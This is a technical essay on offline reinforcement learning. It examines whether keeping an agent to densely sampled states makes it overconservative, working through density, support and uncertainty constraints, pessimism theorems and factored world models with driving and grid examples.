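# Overconservatism in agents confined to densely sampled states

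## The case against keeping an agent in well-sampled states

A planning agent predicts the results of the actions open to it and takes the ones with the best predicted result. In a board game, a programmer can supply the predictor, because the rules state exactly what follows each move. Nobody can write such rules for a road or a kitchen, so engineers train the predictor on recordings. This kind of predictor, called a world model, takes the current state and an action as input and outputs what happens next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world and try out actions in them first.

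In offline reinforcement learning, which is often the only option, the agent learns entirely from a fixed record of past experience, with no new trials. Whatever chose the actions in the record, such as a human driver, an older program, or a mixture of both, is called the behaviour policy. Because a model may be wrong where the record has gaps, a simple safety rule is to keep the agent to states and actions that appear often in the record.

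Keeping an agent in well-sampled states can rule out rare situations that it understands well. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an American driving in Britain. She has driven almost entirely on the right, and only a little on the left since renting a car. But the steering and brakes work as they did at home, and she knows what lanes and other cars are. A rule that confined her to well-sampled states would keep her off British roads, even though she could probably predict most of what happens on them.

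### Why a learned model fails away from its data

Most world models learn to predict one step. A plan needs many steps, so the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a work on controlling quadrotor drones, explains that after the first step the model starts from a state slightly off the true path, which alters every later input. This is called compounding error. Suppose each prediction adds a fresh error of one centimetre and the system multiplies existing errors by 1.2 at every step. After 20 steps the error can reach about 1.9 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. If the system instead shrinks existing errors by a tenth per step, the total stays under nine centimetres over the same 20 steps. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the system's dynamics mattered most for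 the size and shape of the error. Drift also carries the model towards states unlike its training data, where each prediction is likely to be worse.

Model exploitation is a separate problem, caused by the planner. A sequence of actions can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a planner that keeps the best-scoring sequences keeps both kinds. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect. In one task, the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. When Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept dropping. One plan ended on the wrong side of the wall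 although the model predicted that it would reach the goal. The damage varied widely across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that they tried, and in six of them the final plan failed at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

### Density, support and uncertainty

Data density, written P(s, a), is how often state s occurs together with action a in the training data. A density constraint sets a threshold c and forbids whatever falls below it:

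P(s, a) ≥ c

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) defines the in-distribution region by a threshold on data density. It notes that checking only the current action against the threshold is not enough, because an action can pass and still lead to a state where no action does. The paper's method looks ahead for such states. The paper also acknowledges that a model can be inaccurate inside the region.

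A bad plan can pass a check that its predicted final state is familiar. Tian and colleagues scored each plan by how close its predicted final state lay to the training data, and the score was no better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from plans that worked. The planner had already optimised those predictions to resemble the goal, so the predicted final state looked ordinary whether or not the plan worked.

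A support constraint is looser. It allows any action that the behaviour policy could have taken in the present state, however rarely. If β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, the condition is:

β(a | s) > 0

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) states the same rule in reverse, requiring the learned policy to give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the behaviour policy. Implementations tend to replace the zero with a small positive threshold. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further by bounding only the average over states, because bounding each state separately is impractical.

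The density and support constraints give different results in rare states, because P(s, a) equals P(s) times β(a | s) and is therefore low for every action when P(s) is low. Suppose the American driver is in a left-hand lane in one of every 10,000 recorded moments, and the density threshold is one in 5,000. Then no action in that lane passes the density constraint, not even one she took every time she was there, but every action she took there passes the support constraint. If a state is missing from the record, β(a | s) is unknown and the support constraint gives no guidance.

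The literature does not use these terms uniformly. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses "density constraint" to mean a limit on how far the agent's policy π may diverge from the behaviour policy, D(π, β) ≤ ε. Mao, Qu and colleagues prove that under such a limit the agent's expected return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A dataset full of bad driving therefore limits how well the agent can drive, even if it also contains some excellent driving. They call the density constraint overly restrictive in many scenarios and the support constraint the least restrictive of the standard constraints.

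A third approach leaves everything open and charges for ignorance. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, as opposed to chance in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual penalty, in which r is the reward, u the uncertainty and λ the strength of the penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

To estimate u, developers commonly train several models on the same data and take the spread of their predictions, u(s, a) = std{μ₁(s, a), …, μₙ(s, a)}. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows how the penalty affects an agent choosing between two slot-machine arms. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. The models' disagreement is roughly ten times as large for the other arm, so with a large enough λ the agent always pulls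 the recorded arm, even when the other pays better. An agent without the penalty tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on one. It does clearly better than the penalised agent when the unknown arm is good, and slightly worse when that arm is bad. The penalty also depends on a decent estimate of u, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates often degrade performance and generalisation.

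### An example in which density and uncertainty disagree

Dense data and low model uncertainty usually go together. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes model uncertainty as inversely related to the density of the training data, and Ni and colleagues report that uncertainty is low for frequently visited states and actions and high for rarely seen ones. Anyone who objects that staying in well-sampled states is overconservative has to accept this as the normal case. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treat low density as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and show that the uncertainty also depends on which functions the model can represent.

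A sum with three data points is enough to see it. A coasting car loses extra speed to a headwind or an uphill slope. The record contains three situations: neither (0 km/h lost), headwind only (2 km/h) and slope only (3 km/h). It contains no case of both at once, so the density there is zero. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a headwind, x₂ be 1 if there is a slope, and y the speed lost. Take models of the form

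y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The three data points force w₀ = 0, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Every model that fits them predicts a loss of 5 km/h for headwind and slope together, so the disagreement is also zero. Adding a term w₁₂x₁x₂, for an effect that appears only when both are present, changes neither the data nor the density. But the data don't constrain w₁₂, so the prediction becomes 5 + w₁₂ and the disagreement has no limit.

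But the models can agree on a wrong prediction. If the real loss with both present is 7 km/h, all the simpler models are wrong by 2 km/h and their spread is still zero. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) reports a related failure with neural networks. The training inputs lay between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4. Several standard methods gave low or flat uncertainty across the gap between those ranges, where a density constraint would have flagged the lack of data.

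How often the favourable version occurs in practice is disputed. Neural networks can represent almost any function, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect such flexible learners to be uncertain wherever data are sparse. A network can be rightly confident about an unrecorded combination only if some structure, either built in by its designers or found during training, plays the role of the missing w₁₂ term.

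### The argument in premises

The overconservatism argument runs as follows.

1. A density constraint forbids states, and actions in them, whose data density falls below a threshold.
2. Some low-density states are new combinations of parts that each occur often in the data.
3. A world model can predict accurately what happens in some of these combinations.
4. Acting well in some of the combinations that the model predicts accurately is sometimes necessary.

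Confining an agent to well-sampled states sometimes prevents it from acting competently. Overconservatism is the loss incurred when the agent forgoes an action that would have been good and whose outcome its model predicts correctly.

Premise 1 is true by definition for a hard threshold. Real methods often use softer penalties, which a large enough reward can outweigh, so the important measurement in practice is how much performance changes when an experimenter tightens or loosens the constraint.

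Premise 2 rests mostly on a count of possible states. Pitis and colleagues observe that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. Eight objects with 20 distinguishable conditions each have 25.6 billion combinations, so a record of a billion moments must miss at least 96% of them. The missing combinations whose parts all appear in the record form a combinatorial gap. The count overstates the problem because many combinations are impossible and many others never matter. Surveys of actual records, and attempts to join or recombine their pieces, are more informative than the count.

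Most of the disagreement is over premise 3, which asserts compositional generalisation, or correct prediction on new combinations of familiar parts. Proofs are relevant to this premise where the environment has factored dynamics, meaning that each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action. For models trained without such a guarantee, the evidence has to come from tests on combinations that the experimenters withheld from training.

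Experiments on tasks that an agent cannot finish without leaving the states in its data bear on premise 4, as do reports from deployed machines. In driving, an agent cannot choose to meet only common situations. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes logged driving as mostly lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, with few of the aggressive cut-ins and near misses with pedestrians that largely decide whether a car is ready for the road. According to *SAFER* (2026), also on driving, staying inside the model's coverage means forgoing the improvement that lies beyond it.

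Premise 4's awkward wording is necessary. If the agent's model were wrong about every rare state the agent has to act in, premises 2 and 3 could be true and the agent would still lose nothing valuable under the constraint. The argument also doesn't explain how the agent can tell the combinations it predicts well from the rest. A defender of density constraints can accept all four premises and reply that a crude rule is the best available until someone provides a better test.

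### What "rare" can mean

A low value of P(s, a) covers at least three kinds of situation, and the argument works for only one of them.

An American driver on an empty British dual carriageway is in a new situation made up of familiar parts. Steering, braking and lane markings all work as she expects. Only the side of the road differs, and that doesn't affect how the car responds.

Black ice is a new element for a driver from Florida, because she has no experience of how tyres behave on it and can't work that out by recombining what she already knows. Pitis and colleagues describe the same limit for factored models, which generalise to a new state and action only if the data include enough samples of the inputs to each separate mechanism. Forbidding or penalising such a situation is reasonable.

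A **new interaction between familiar parts** is harder to spot. On a narrow lane she meets a car head-on, and both drivers swerve. At home both would go to their own right and miss each other. Here she goes right out of habit and the other driver goes left, so they end up on the same side of the road and collide. She has seen oncoming cars and emergency swerves before, but the way they interact is new, which is the w₁₂ term again. Similarly, in one of the test arenas that Pitis and colleagues built, horizontal and vertical movements act independently in most of the space but affect each other in one quadrant. A model built to treat them as independent everywhere is wrong in that quadrant, however much data it has from the others.

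A density constraint treats these cases alike, because density is a single number. Model disagreement should pick out the ice, but it may miss the swerve if all the models share the assumption that nothing new happens when the parts interact. Pitis and colleagues still want the agent to stay where its models generalise well, as the usual offline methods do, but they argue that this region extends beyond the recorded states. They set its boundary by checking whether there is enough data on each mechanism, which requires knowing which parts affect which.

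### The driver's problem in simulation

Several groups have tested versions of the driver's problem on machines, mostly using policies, which map situations directly to actions, rather than learned world models. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston and ran it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42% of episodes. A policy trained on Singapore drivers kept to the left in Boston and drove one car head-on into another within four seconds. The cities differ in road layout as well as driving side, and far more of the failures in Singapore involved leaving the road than hitting another vehicle.

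The same researchers then let the Boston policy practise in a simulator built on Singapore's map, with no recordings of local drivers. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, while extra practice on Boston's roads helped much less. The simulator computes how cars move by fixed rules, so it stands in for a world model that predicts the new combination correctly. With it, the agent learned to drive where it had no demonstrations. This supports the step from accurate prediction to competent action, but it leaves premise 3 open because the simulator was written by engineers, not learned from data. The policy also still relied partly on the Boston recordings, since a mild penalty for departing from the Boston policy helped to keep its driving human-like.

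Wu and colleagues found that a driving policy could transfer to a city whose map it had not trained on. They trained policies by self-play, in which copies of the policy share the road, and varied vehicle behaviour and rewards between episodes. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, a policy trained only on right-hand-traffic maps scored 0.747 on a measure of resemblance to human driving, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. Each score comes from only about 100 scenarios, but a policy that had simply memorised "keep right" should have done far worse.

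Both groups gave their policies lanes and vehicles as separate, labelled quantities, which cameras do not supply. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tested networks that steer from images, and training on mirrored American footage alone led them to misinterpret left-hand roads. But one network trained on the mirrored footage and then fine-tuned on real left-hand driving ended with about 16% less error than one trained first on the ordinary footage. So driving on the left seems to be a new combination of familiar parts only if the system already represents the road in those parts.

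## Theory: when an unseen combination can be predicted

A larger version of the coasting-car sum shows how much a model can work out about situations that nobody recorded. Take ten wind strengths, numbered from 1 (still air) to 10 (a gale), and ten roads of equal length, numbered from 1 (flat) to 10 (steepest). The wind is the state and the choice of road is the agent's action. Let f(i, j) be the speed, in km/h, that the car loses in wind i on road j, and suppose that wind and road simply add up:

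f(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The driver who made the record tried every road in still air but kept to the flat road whenever the wind blew. The record therefore fills one row and one column of a 10-by-10 grid. The row and the column share a cell, so 19 of the 100 cells have data and 81 have none.

### Filling in the grid

Three recorded cells are enough to predict any unseen one:

f(i, 1) + f(1, j) − f(1, 1) = (aᵢ + b₁) + (a₁ + bⱼ) − (a₁ + b₁) = aᵢ + bⱼ = f(i, j)

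Say the car loses 4 km/h on the flat in still air, 10 km/h on the flat in wind 7, and 9 km/h on road 6 in still air. Then it must lose 10 + 9 − 4 = 15 km/h on road 6 in wind 7, although nobody has driven there in that wind.

Real measurements vary, so suppose the record holds n runs in each of the 19 cells, with independent errors of variance σ². The additive model has 19 free parameters and fits the 19 cell averages exactly, so its error variance at a recorded cell is that of the average, σ²/n. At an unseen cell, the prediction combines three averages. Their variances add even where the formula subtracts, so the error variance is 3σ²/n. The typical error is therefore √3, or about 1.7, times as large as at a recorded cell. With σ = 2 km/h and 100 runs per cell, it is about 0.35 km/h at an unseen cell and 0.2 km/h at a recorded one.

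A density constraint forbids all 81 unseen cells at any positive threshold. The looser support constraint forbids them too, because the driver never drove on a sloping road in wind.

The prediction also depends on which roads were recorded in which winds. Suppose a different driver always took road 1 in wind 1, road 2 in wind 2 and so on. The record would include every wind and every road, but f(7, 6) could be anything, because raising a₇ and lowering b₇ by the same amount changes no recorded sum. A model could ignore the road and predict this record perfectly from the wind. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *AnyGoal*, a benchmark for world models: if the recorded actions follow from the state by a fixed rule, a model that ignores the action can reach zero training error.

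The new case must therefore be a combination of recorded ones. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves that if the effects of interventions add up, the recorded interventions determine the outcome of any new one that is a linear combination of them. Cell (7, 6) meets this requirement for the first driver's record, because it equals (7, 1) plus (1, 6) minus (1, 1), but it does not meet it for the second driver's.

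Some records determine the whole grid but give imprecise predictions. Suppose the record again has 19 cells, but they form a staircase from (1, 1) to (2, 1) to (2, 2) to (3, 2), and so on up to (10, 10). Predicting road 10 in still air now requires alternately adding and subtracting all 19 averages, so the error variance is 19σ²/n.

### What pessimism guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives theorems about caution. It starts with a learner that takes whichever action has the highest average reward in the record. An action with few recorded trials has an unreliable average, and where there are many such actions, one of them will probably look good by luck. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and 100 trials, while twenty others have a true average reward of 0 and one trial each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The learner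 will then choose one of the twenty about 97% of the time. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice and the errors come from the same data, and it is closely related to model exploitation.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty of 3/√N from each action's score, where N is the number of trials, so the penalty shrinks as trials accumulate. The good action then scores about 0.7, a worthless one can beat it only with a very lucky draw, and the learner chooses wrongly about 0.2% of the time.

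Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step h it estimates the value of each action a in each state s, subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), and keeps the action with the highest remaining score. The penalty has to satisfy one condition: with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate anywhere is wrong by more than its own penalty. The theorem then bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one:

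shortfall ≤ 2 Σₕ E*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

E* is the average over the path that the best policy would take, so the agent loses at most twice the penalties along that path. Poorly recorded dead ends do not increase this bound. The theorem assumes only that the record comes from the same environment, not that it covers any particular amount of it.

This is the best formal defence of caution, and a density constraint can look like a crude version of it. But the guarantee is useful only if the penalties along the best path are small, and their size depends on how the designer computes Γ.

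### Charging for rare states or for uncovered features

The simplest penalty counts visits. If N(s, a) is the number of times the record contains action a in state s, then

Γ(s, a) = β / √(N(s, a) + λ)

where β sets the overall scale and λ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Jin and colleagues set λ to 1. For environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, they use a more general formula:

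Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Here φ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state and action. The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over every entry in the record, plus λ along the diagonal, so it measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. The first formula, the count-based penalty, is the special case of the second in which each of the 100 cells has its own feature, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere.

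The additive grid needs only 20 features, one for each wind and one for each road. Cell (7, 6) has a 1 for wind 7, a 1 for road 6 and zeros for the rest. With λ = 1, the penalties come out as follows, in units of β:

| Penalty | Recorded cell, n = 100 | Unseen cell, n = 100 | Recorded cell, n = 10,000 | Unseen cell, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based (100 features) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
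| Additive (20 features) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.017 |

The additive penalty reproduces the factor of √3. The count-based penalty at an unseen cell never falls, however often the driver repeats the 19 recorded cells. With one feature per cell, the estimate for a cell without data is zero before any penalty. The algorithm raises negative scores to zero, so every unseen cell gets the lowest possible score and is effectively banned.

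The additive penalty is not always small, though. If wind 10 is deleted from the record, no data remain on its feature, and all ten cells with that wind get a penalty of about β, no matter how much data the other cells hold. The penalty is also about β for road 6 in wind 7 on the record of the driver who matched roads to winds, although both the road and the wind appear in that record. The penalty is large when the data leave a state's direction in feature space undetermined, whether or not the state is rare. Jin and colleagues also interpret the penalty in terms of information. When the penalty is small, its square, leaving out the factor β, is roughly twice the information that one more observation at that point would add about the model's weights. Where the model can already predict the result, another observation adds little information and the penalty is low.

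Jin and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid much of this penalty in the worst case. For every algorithm, there is a linear environment and a record on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant fraction of the sum of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) along the best path. Pessimism matches this bound up to the factor β, which grows with the number of features and the number of steps. The theory therefore supports caution about features the record doesn't cover, but it supports caution about rare states only when every state needs its own feature.

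Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, reach a similar conclusion by another method. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the record about as well as the best one does. It scores each policy by its value under the least favourable of these models, and picks the policy with the highest score. The result competes with any policy that the record covers, so everything depends on what "covers" means. The usual measure is a density ratio:

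C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / ρ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the comparison policy visits a state and action, and ρ(s, a) is their share of the record. A single visit to an unseen cell makes C infinite and the guarantee worthless. For models that are linear in known features, Uehara and Sun replace C with a ratio of feature coverage, which can stay finite when C is infinite.

In the grid, if the record is spread evenly over its 19 cells, a policy that always uses one cell of the recorded row or column, other than the shared one, has a density ratio and a feature ratio of 19. A policy that always uses an unseen cell has an infinite density ratio but a feature ratio of 57. The bound grows with the square root of the feature ratio, so it is again √3 times as large for the unseen cell.

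All this assumes that the designer knows the features. Uehara and Sun also treat a case in which the algorithm has to learn them. Their guarantee then also requires that the ratio of the comparison policy's probability of an action to the behaviour policy's be finite in every state. This is much weaker than requiring a finite C, but it brings back the support constraint, and the grid fails it because the driver never took a slope in a wind. The theorem shows only that this condition is sufficient, so learned features won't necessarily fail on such cells. But the guarantee for the 81 cells depends on someone having specified the additive form in advance.

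### How factored dynamics reduce the data needed

In the additive grid, one outcome has two causes, but factored dynamics can be simpler. Suppose the wind only pushes the car sideways and the slope only slows it down. Predicting both outcomes in cell (7, 6) then requires just the sideways push for wind 7 and the slowing for road 6, which are both in the record. No subtraction is needed, and the error doesn't triple.

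Pitis and colleagues, who gave the example of the American driver in Britain, prove how much data this structure saves. They call each rule that produces one part of the next state a mechanism, and the parts of the current state and action that it depends on are its parents. Their Theorem 1 requires

n ≥ c k² |cᵢ| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

and concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

max over (s, a) of ‖P(s, a) − P_θ(s, a)‖₁ ≤ ε

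The symbols are:

- n is the number of recorded samples for each mechanism at each setting of its parents.
- k is the number of mechanisms, and |cᵢ| is the number of values that the output of mechanism i can take.
- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
- P(s, a) is the true probability distribution over next states, and P_θ(s, a) is the learned one.
- ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions.
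- ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The proof first bounds the error of one mechanism at one setting of its parents, which is a matter of estimating frequencies from n samples. If all k mechanisms are within ε/k of the truth, the whole prediction is within ε, and this requirement produces the factor k². Finally, the proof extends the bound to every state and action at once, including those missing from the record. This step introduces the logarithm. Each setting of each mechanism's parents must still appear n times, and one recorded moment supplies a sample to every mechanism.

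Corollary 1 turns this into a total number of samples, N:

N ≥ c m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k) log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

The new symbol m is the number of regions of the state-action space that have their own pattern of dependence. If one pattern holds everywhere, m = 1. For comparison, Pitis and colleagues quote the standard bound for a model that treats each state as a single unit:

N ≥ c |S|²|A| log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

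With a million states, a thousand actions, three mechanisms and m = 1, each mechanism's output can take 100 values, since 100³ is a million. Its parents have about 1,000 settings, since 1,000³ is a billion, the number of state-action pairs. If we omit the constant, the logarithm and ε, which appear in both bounds, the theorem's bound is 3² × 100 = 900 samples for each of the 1,000 settings, or 9 × 10⁵ in total. The unfactored model needs 10¹⁵, about a billion times as many.

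With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the omitted terms multiply both totals by about 2,400. The factored model then needs roughly two billion samples, which is more than the billion pairs that exist. Pitis and colleagues infer that, in large enough spaces, a factored model must generalise to unseen states and actions because it can learn from fewer samples than there are pairs. This space is too small for that inference, but one with six mechanisms, 10¹² states and a thousand actions would be large enough. The same calculation gives about four billion samples for its 10¹⁵ pairs, so nearly all the pairs that the model predicts accurately would be absent from the record.

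A larger worry is m, because objects that move independently most of the time may still collide or push one another, and each pattern of influence needs its own data. Pitis and colleagues expect m to grow exponentially with the number of mechanisms but still find an exponential saving. Their estimate of the number of possible patterns, k2ᵏ, looks too low. Each of k inputs may or may not affect each of k outputs, which allows 2^(k²) patterns. Three mechanisms allow 512 patterns, and even if all of them occurred, the data requirement would rise only eightfold. Ten mechanisms allow 2¹⁰⁰, so the theorem helps only if very few of the possible patterns occur in a real environment.

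The theorem also takes the dependences as known, so it has nothing to say about a large neural network trained on video.

### Why values and policies may not generalise with the model

An agent may act without ever using a world model. Many agents act from a policy, or from a value function, which estimates total future reward from each state. The accuracy of one-step predictions in unseen cells doesn't transfer to either.

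Suppose the car in the additive grid enters the road at 14 km/h and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the end and 0 if it stalls. Suppose also that no recorded run lost more than 13 km/h, so all 19 recorded cells are successes. A value function fitted additively to these records predicts 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for road 6 in wind 7, a certain success. The world model predicts a loss of 15 km/h there, so the car stalls. The speed lost is additive in wind and road, but success is not, because it depends on whether the total loss crosses a threshold.

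Longer tasks make this worse. Pitis and colleagues give the example of pool. While the balls are far apart, each one's next position depends only on its own motion, so the one-step dynamics have few dependences. But a good player plans for later collisions, so the value of a shot depends on where all the balls are. Uehara and Sun cite Koller and Parr's result that the optimal policy and action values of a factored environment are not themselves factored, and take this as a reason to learn a model.

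Pitis and colleagues leave open the possibility that values sometimes generalise. A value function may do well if it covers only parts of an environment that never interact. For other cases, they propose using the world model where it is reliable to generate unseen states and actions, predict the results and train the agent on them (a later section describes the results of this approach). In the example, the model would generate the stall on road 6 in wind 7, and the value function could learn from that failure.

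If an agent acts from a value function trained only on recorded data, a safety rule that keeps it near that data protects it from errors that a good world model wouldn't make. The overconservatism argument is about the world model's predictions, so it applies to an agent that plans with the model or trains on its output.

### A familiarity test for each mechanism

Because of Theorem 1, Pitis and colleagues judge familiarity by the data on each mechanism. Nam and colleagues divide behaviour into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping, and state the condition for each one. Within a regime r, let uₖ be the part of the state and action that mechanism k depends on. An unseen combination can be predicted if every uₖ lies within the range of inputs that mechanism k received in that regime during training.

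They derive an error bound from this. Let εₖ be the worst error of learned mechanism k on its training inputs. The error on the new combination is then at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

where K is the number of mechanisms. Two mechanisms with worst errors of 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined error of at most 0.5. The proof is short, since each mechanism receives an input of a kind it has already learned and the separate errors combine by Pythagoras. Most of the work is in the assumptions. The dynamics must be the same in training and in use, and each mechanism must depend on only a few variables. Training must also have found the true mechanisms, and the agent must be able to tell which regime it is in. Nam and colleagues call the result an illustrative sufficient condition and do not claim that recordings of expert behaviour are enough to find the mechanisms.

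A designer can turn the condition into a rule for a planner. Before taking an action, the planner works out the current regime, lists the parents of each part of the next state, and checks how often their present values occurred together in the training data. It goes ahead only if every mechanism passes:

P(uₖ, r) ≥ c for every k

The threshold c applies to frequency, as in the density constraint. Any state and action that passes the density constraint also passes this test at the same threshold, because a part of a situation occurs at least as often as the whole. However, some that pass this test fail the density constraint. If wind causes only drift and slope causes only slowing, all 81 unseen cells pass this test, provided that each wind and each road is common enough in the record.

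An agent can also apply pessimism to each mechanism separately. For factored environments, Uehara and Sun give a version of their algorithm that measures coverage by the worst density ratio among the individual mechanisms. They prove that this ratio is never larger than the ordinary density ratio, and that their guarantee holds with it. A cautious agent therefore doesn't have to measure familiarity by whole states to get a formal guarantee.

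The test depends on a correct list of parents. In the additive grid, the speed lost depends on both wind and road, so its parents are the pair. The test looks up the pair (7, 6), finds no data and rejects the cell, as the density constraint does. To admit the cell, the designer has to add that the speed lost is the sum of a wind effect and a road effect. The record must then cover each wind and each road, and must also make it possible to separate their effects, which it didn't for the driver who matched roads to winds. The feature-based penalty measures how well the record separates them.

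The test gives the right answer for the American driver's cases, with one possible exception. The empty British dual carriageway passes because steering, braking and lane-keeping all receive familiar inputs. Black ice fails because the mechanism for grip has no data on it. The head-on swerve should also fail, but it passes if the list of inputs for "collision" omits the direction in which either driver turns.

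The theorem's condition is stricter than a check on each variable separately. Nam and colleagues check that the agent's position, the block's position, the action and other variables in their benchmark tasks each stay within their training range. But a mechanism for pushing a block depends on several of these variables at once, and their combination can be new even when each value is within range. When a model fails such a task, the theorem's condition may therefore not have been met.

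Song, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Compositional Conservatism*, apply caution to parts in a way that needs no list of causes. They split a state x into an anchor x̃, which is a state close to the recorded ones, and the difference x − x̃. They then approximate the policy and the value function in the form

f(x) ≈ φ₁(x − x̃) · φ₂(x̃)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are learned functions that each return a list of numbers, and the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A state may lie outside the record although its anchor and its difference are both familiar. Caution then means choosing anchors and differences that occurred in training. The theory behind the method requires the record to cover enough pairs of anchors and differences, the anchors to vary enough, and the true function to have this product form. The last requirement is a lot to ask of a value function, given how the stalling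 car and the pool balls behave.

### A hidden interaction

So far the additive form has been true by assumption. Now suppose that road 6 runs past a gap in the hills that funnels wind 7 onto the car and leaves every other wind alone. On road 6 in wind 7 the car loses 20 km/h instead of 15. Nothing else changes:

g(i, j) = f(i, j) + 5 if i = 7 and j = 6

g(i, j) = f(i, j) otherwise

The 19 recorded cells have the same values under f and g, so the additive model fits g as well as it fits f, and its training error is still zero apart from measurement noise. It still predicts 15 km/h for the unseen cell, which is wrong by 5 km/h under g. More data makes this wrong prediction look more reliable, because raising the number of runs per recorded cell from 100 to 10,000 cuts its standard error from 0.35 to 0.035 km/h.

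No method that relies on the record alone can do better, because the record is equally probable under f and g. Given that record, any such method makes the same prediction in both worlds. The true value is 15 in one and 20 in the other, so every prediction is off by at least 2.5 km/h in one of them. The extra 5 km/h was arbitrary, so the unavoidable error has no upper limit. Holding back some of the record as a test set doesn't help, because the held-back runs come from the same 19 cells. Comparing several additive models doesn't help either, because they agree on the wrong answer, as they did in the coasting-car sum.

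Partial knowledge of the shape of f isn't enough to predict an unseen combination. Suppose an engineer knows only that more wind or a steeper road never reduces the loss. Then the loss on road 6 in wind 7 must be at least 10 km/h, the larger of the two recorded losses, but it could also be 50. *Engression* (2023), a work on statistical extrapolation, notes that two increasing functions, or two decreasing ones, can agree on every training input and differ by any amount elsewhere. According to *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, data can reveal the effect of each recorded intervention, up to a rotation, without any assumption that effects add up. Predicting a combination requires that assumption.

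The hidden interaction also invalidates the additive penalty, which requires the true outcome to be a sum. Under g, this penalty shrinks towards zero while the error stays at 5 km/h, so it no longer bounds the error, and Jin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. Uehara and Sun's assumption that the true model is among the candidates also fails, because g is not additive. The count-based penalty remains valid because a table with one entry per cell can represent any interaction. However, it treats all 81 cells as unknown, so using it means giving up 80 correct predictions to avoid one wrong one.

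Those numbers support the objection only if wrong predictions are rare and tolerable, and the agent can't tell from the record whether they are. New trials could help it find out, but an offline agent can't run any. Even an agent that could try ten of the 81 unseen cells at random would have only a 12% chance of finding a bad cell if there were one, and a 67% chance of finding at least one if there were eight.

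An engineer who can't rule out interactions may still be able to limit their size. If wind-tunnel tests or the physics of drag show that no interaction can exceed B km/h, the prediction is wrong by at most B plus the measurement error. With B = 2, a planner could treat the predicted loss of 15 km/h as a possible 17, add a little for measurement error, and take road 6 in wind 7 only when the car is going faster than the total.

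## Experiments that tighten and loosen the constraint

If a density constraint makes an agent overconservative, loosening the constraint should improve the agent's performance at first, then worsen it once the planner starts to exploit the model's errors. Several groups have varied the strictness of a constraint and measured the result, mostly with simulated robots and mazes. Some of their agents plan or train with a world model. Others use a policy or value function learned directly from the recorded data, so their results are less relevant here.

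### Looking ahead for dead ends

Kang and colleagues use an example on a number line to show why a density constraint has to look ahead. In a small version of it, an agent stands at position 0. Each step to the right earns a reward of 1 and each step to the left costs 1. The record contains 800 moves:

- 100 steps to the right from each of positions 0, 1 and 2
- 100 steps to the left from each of positions 0, −1 and −2
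- 100 cases of standing still at −3
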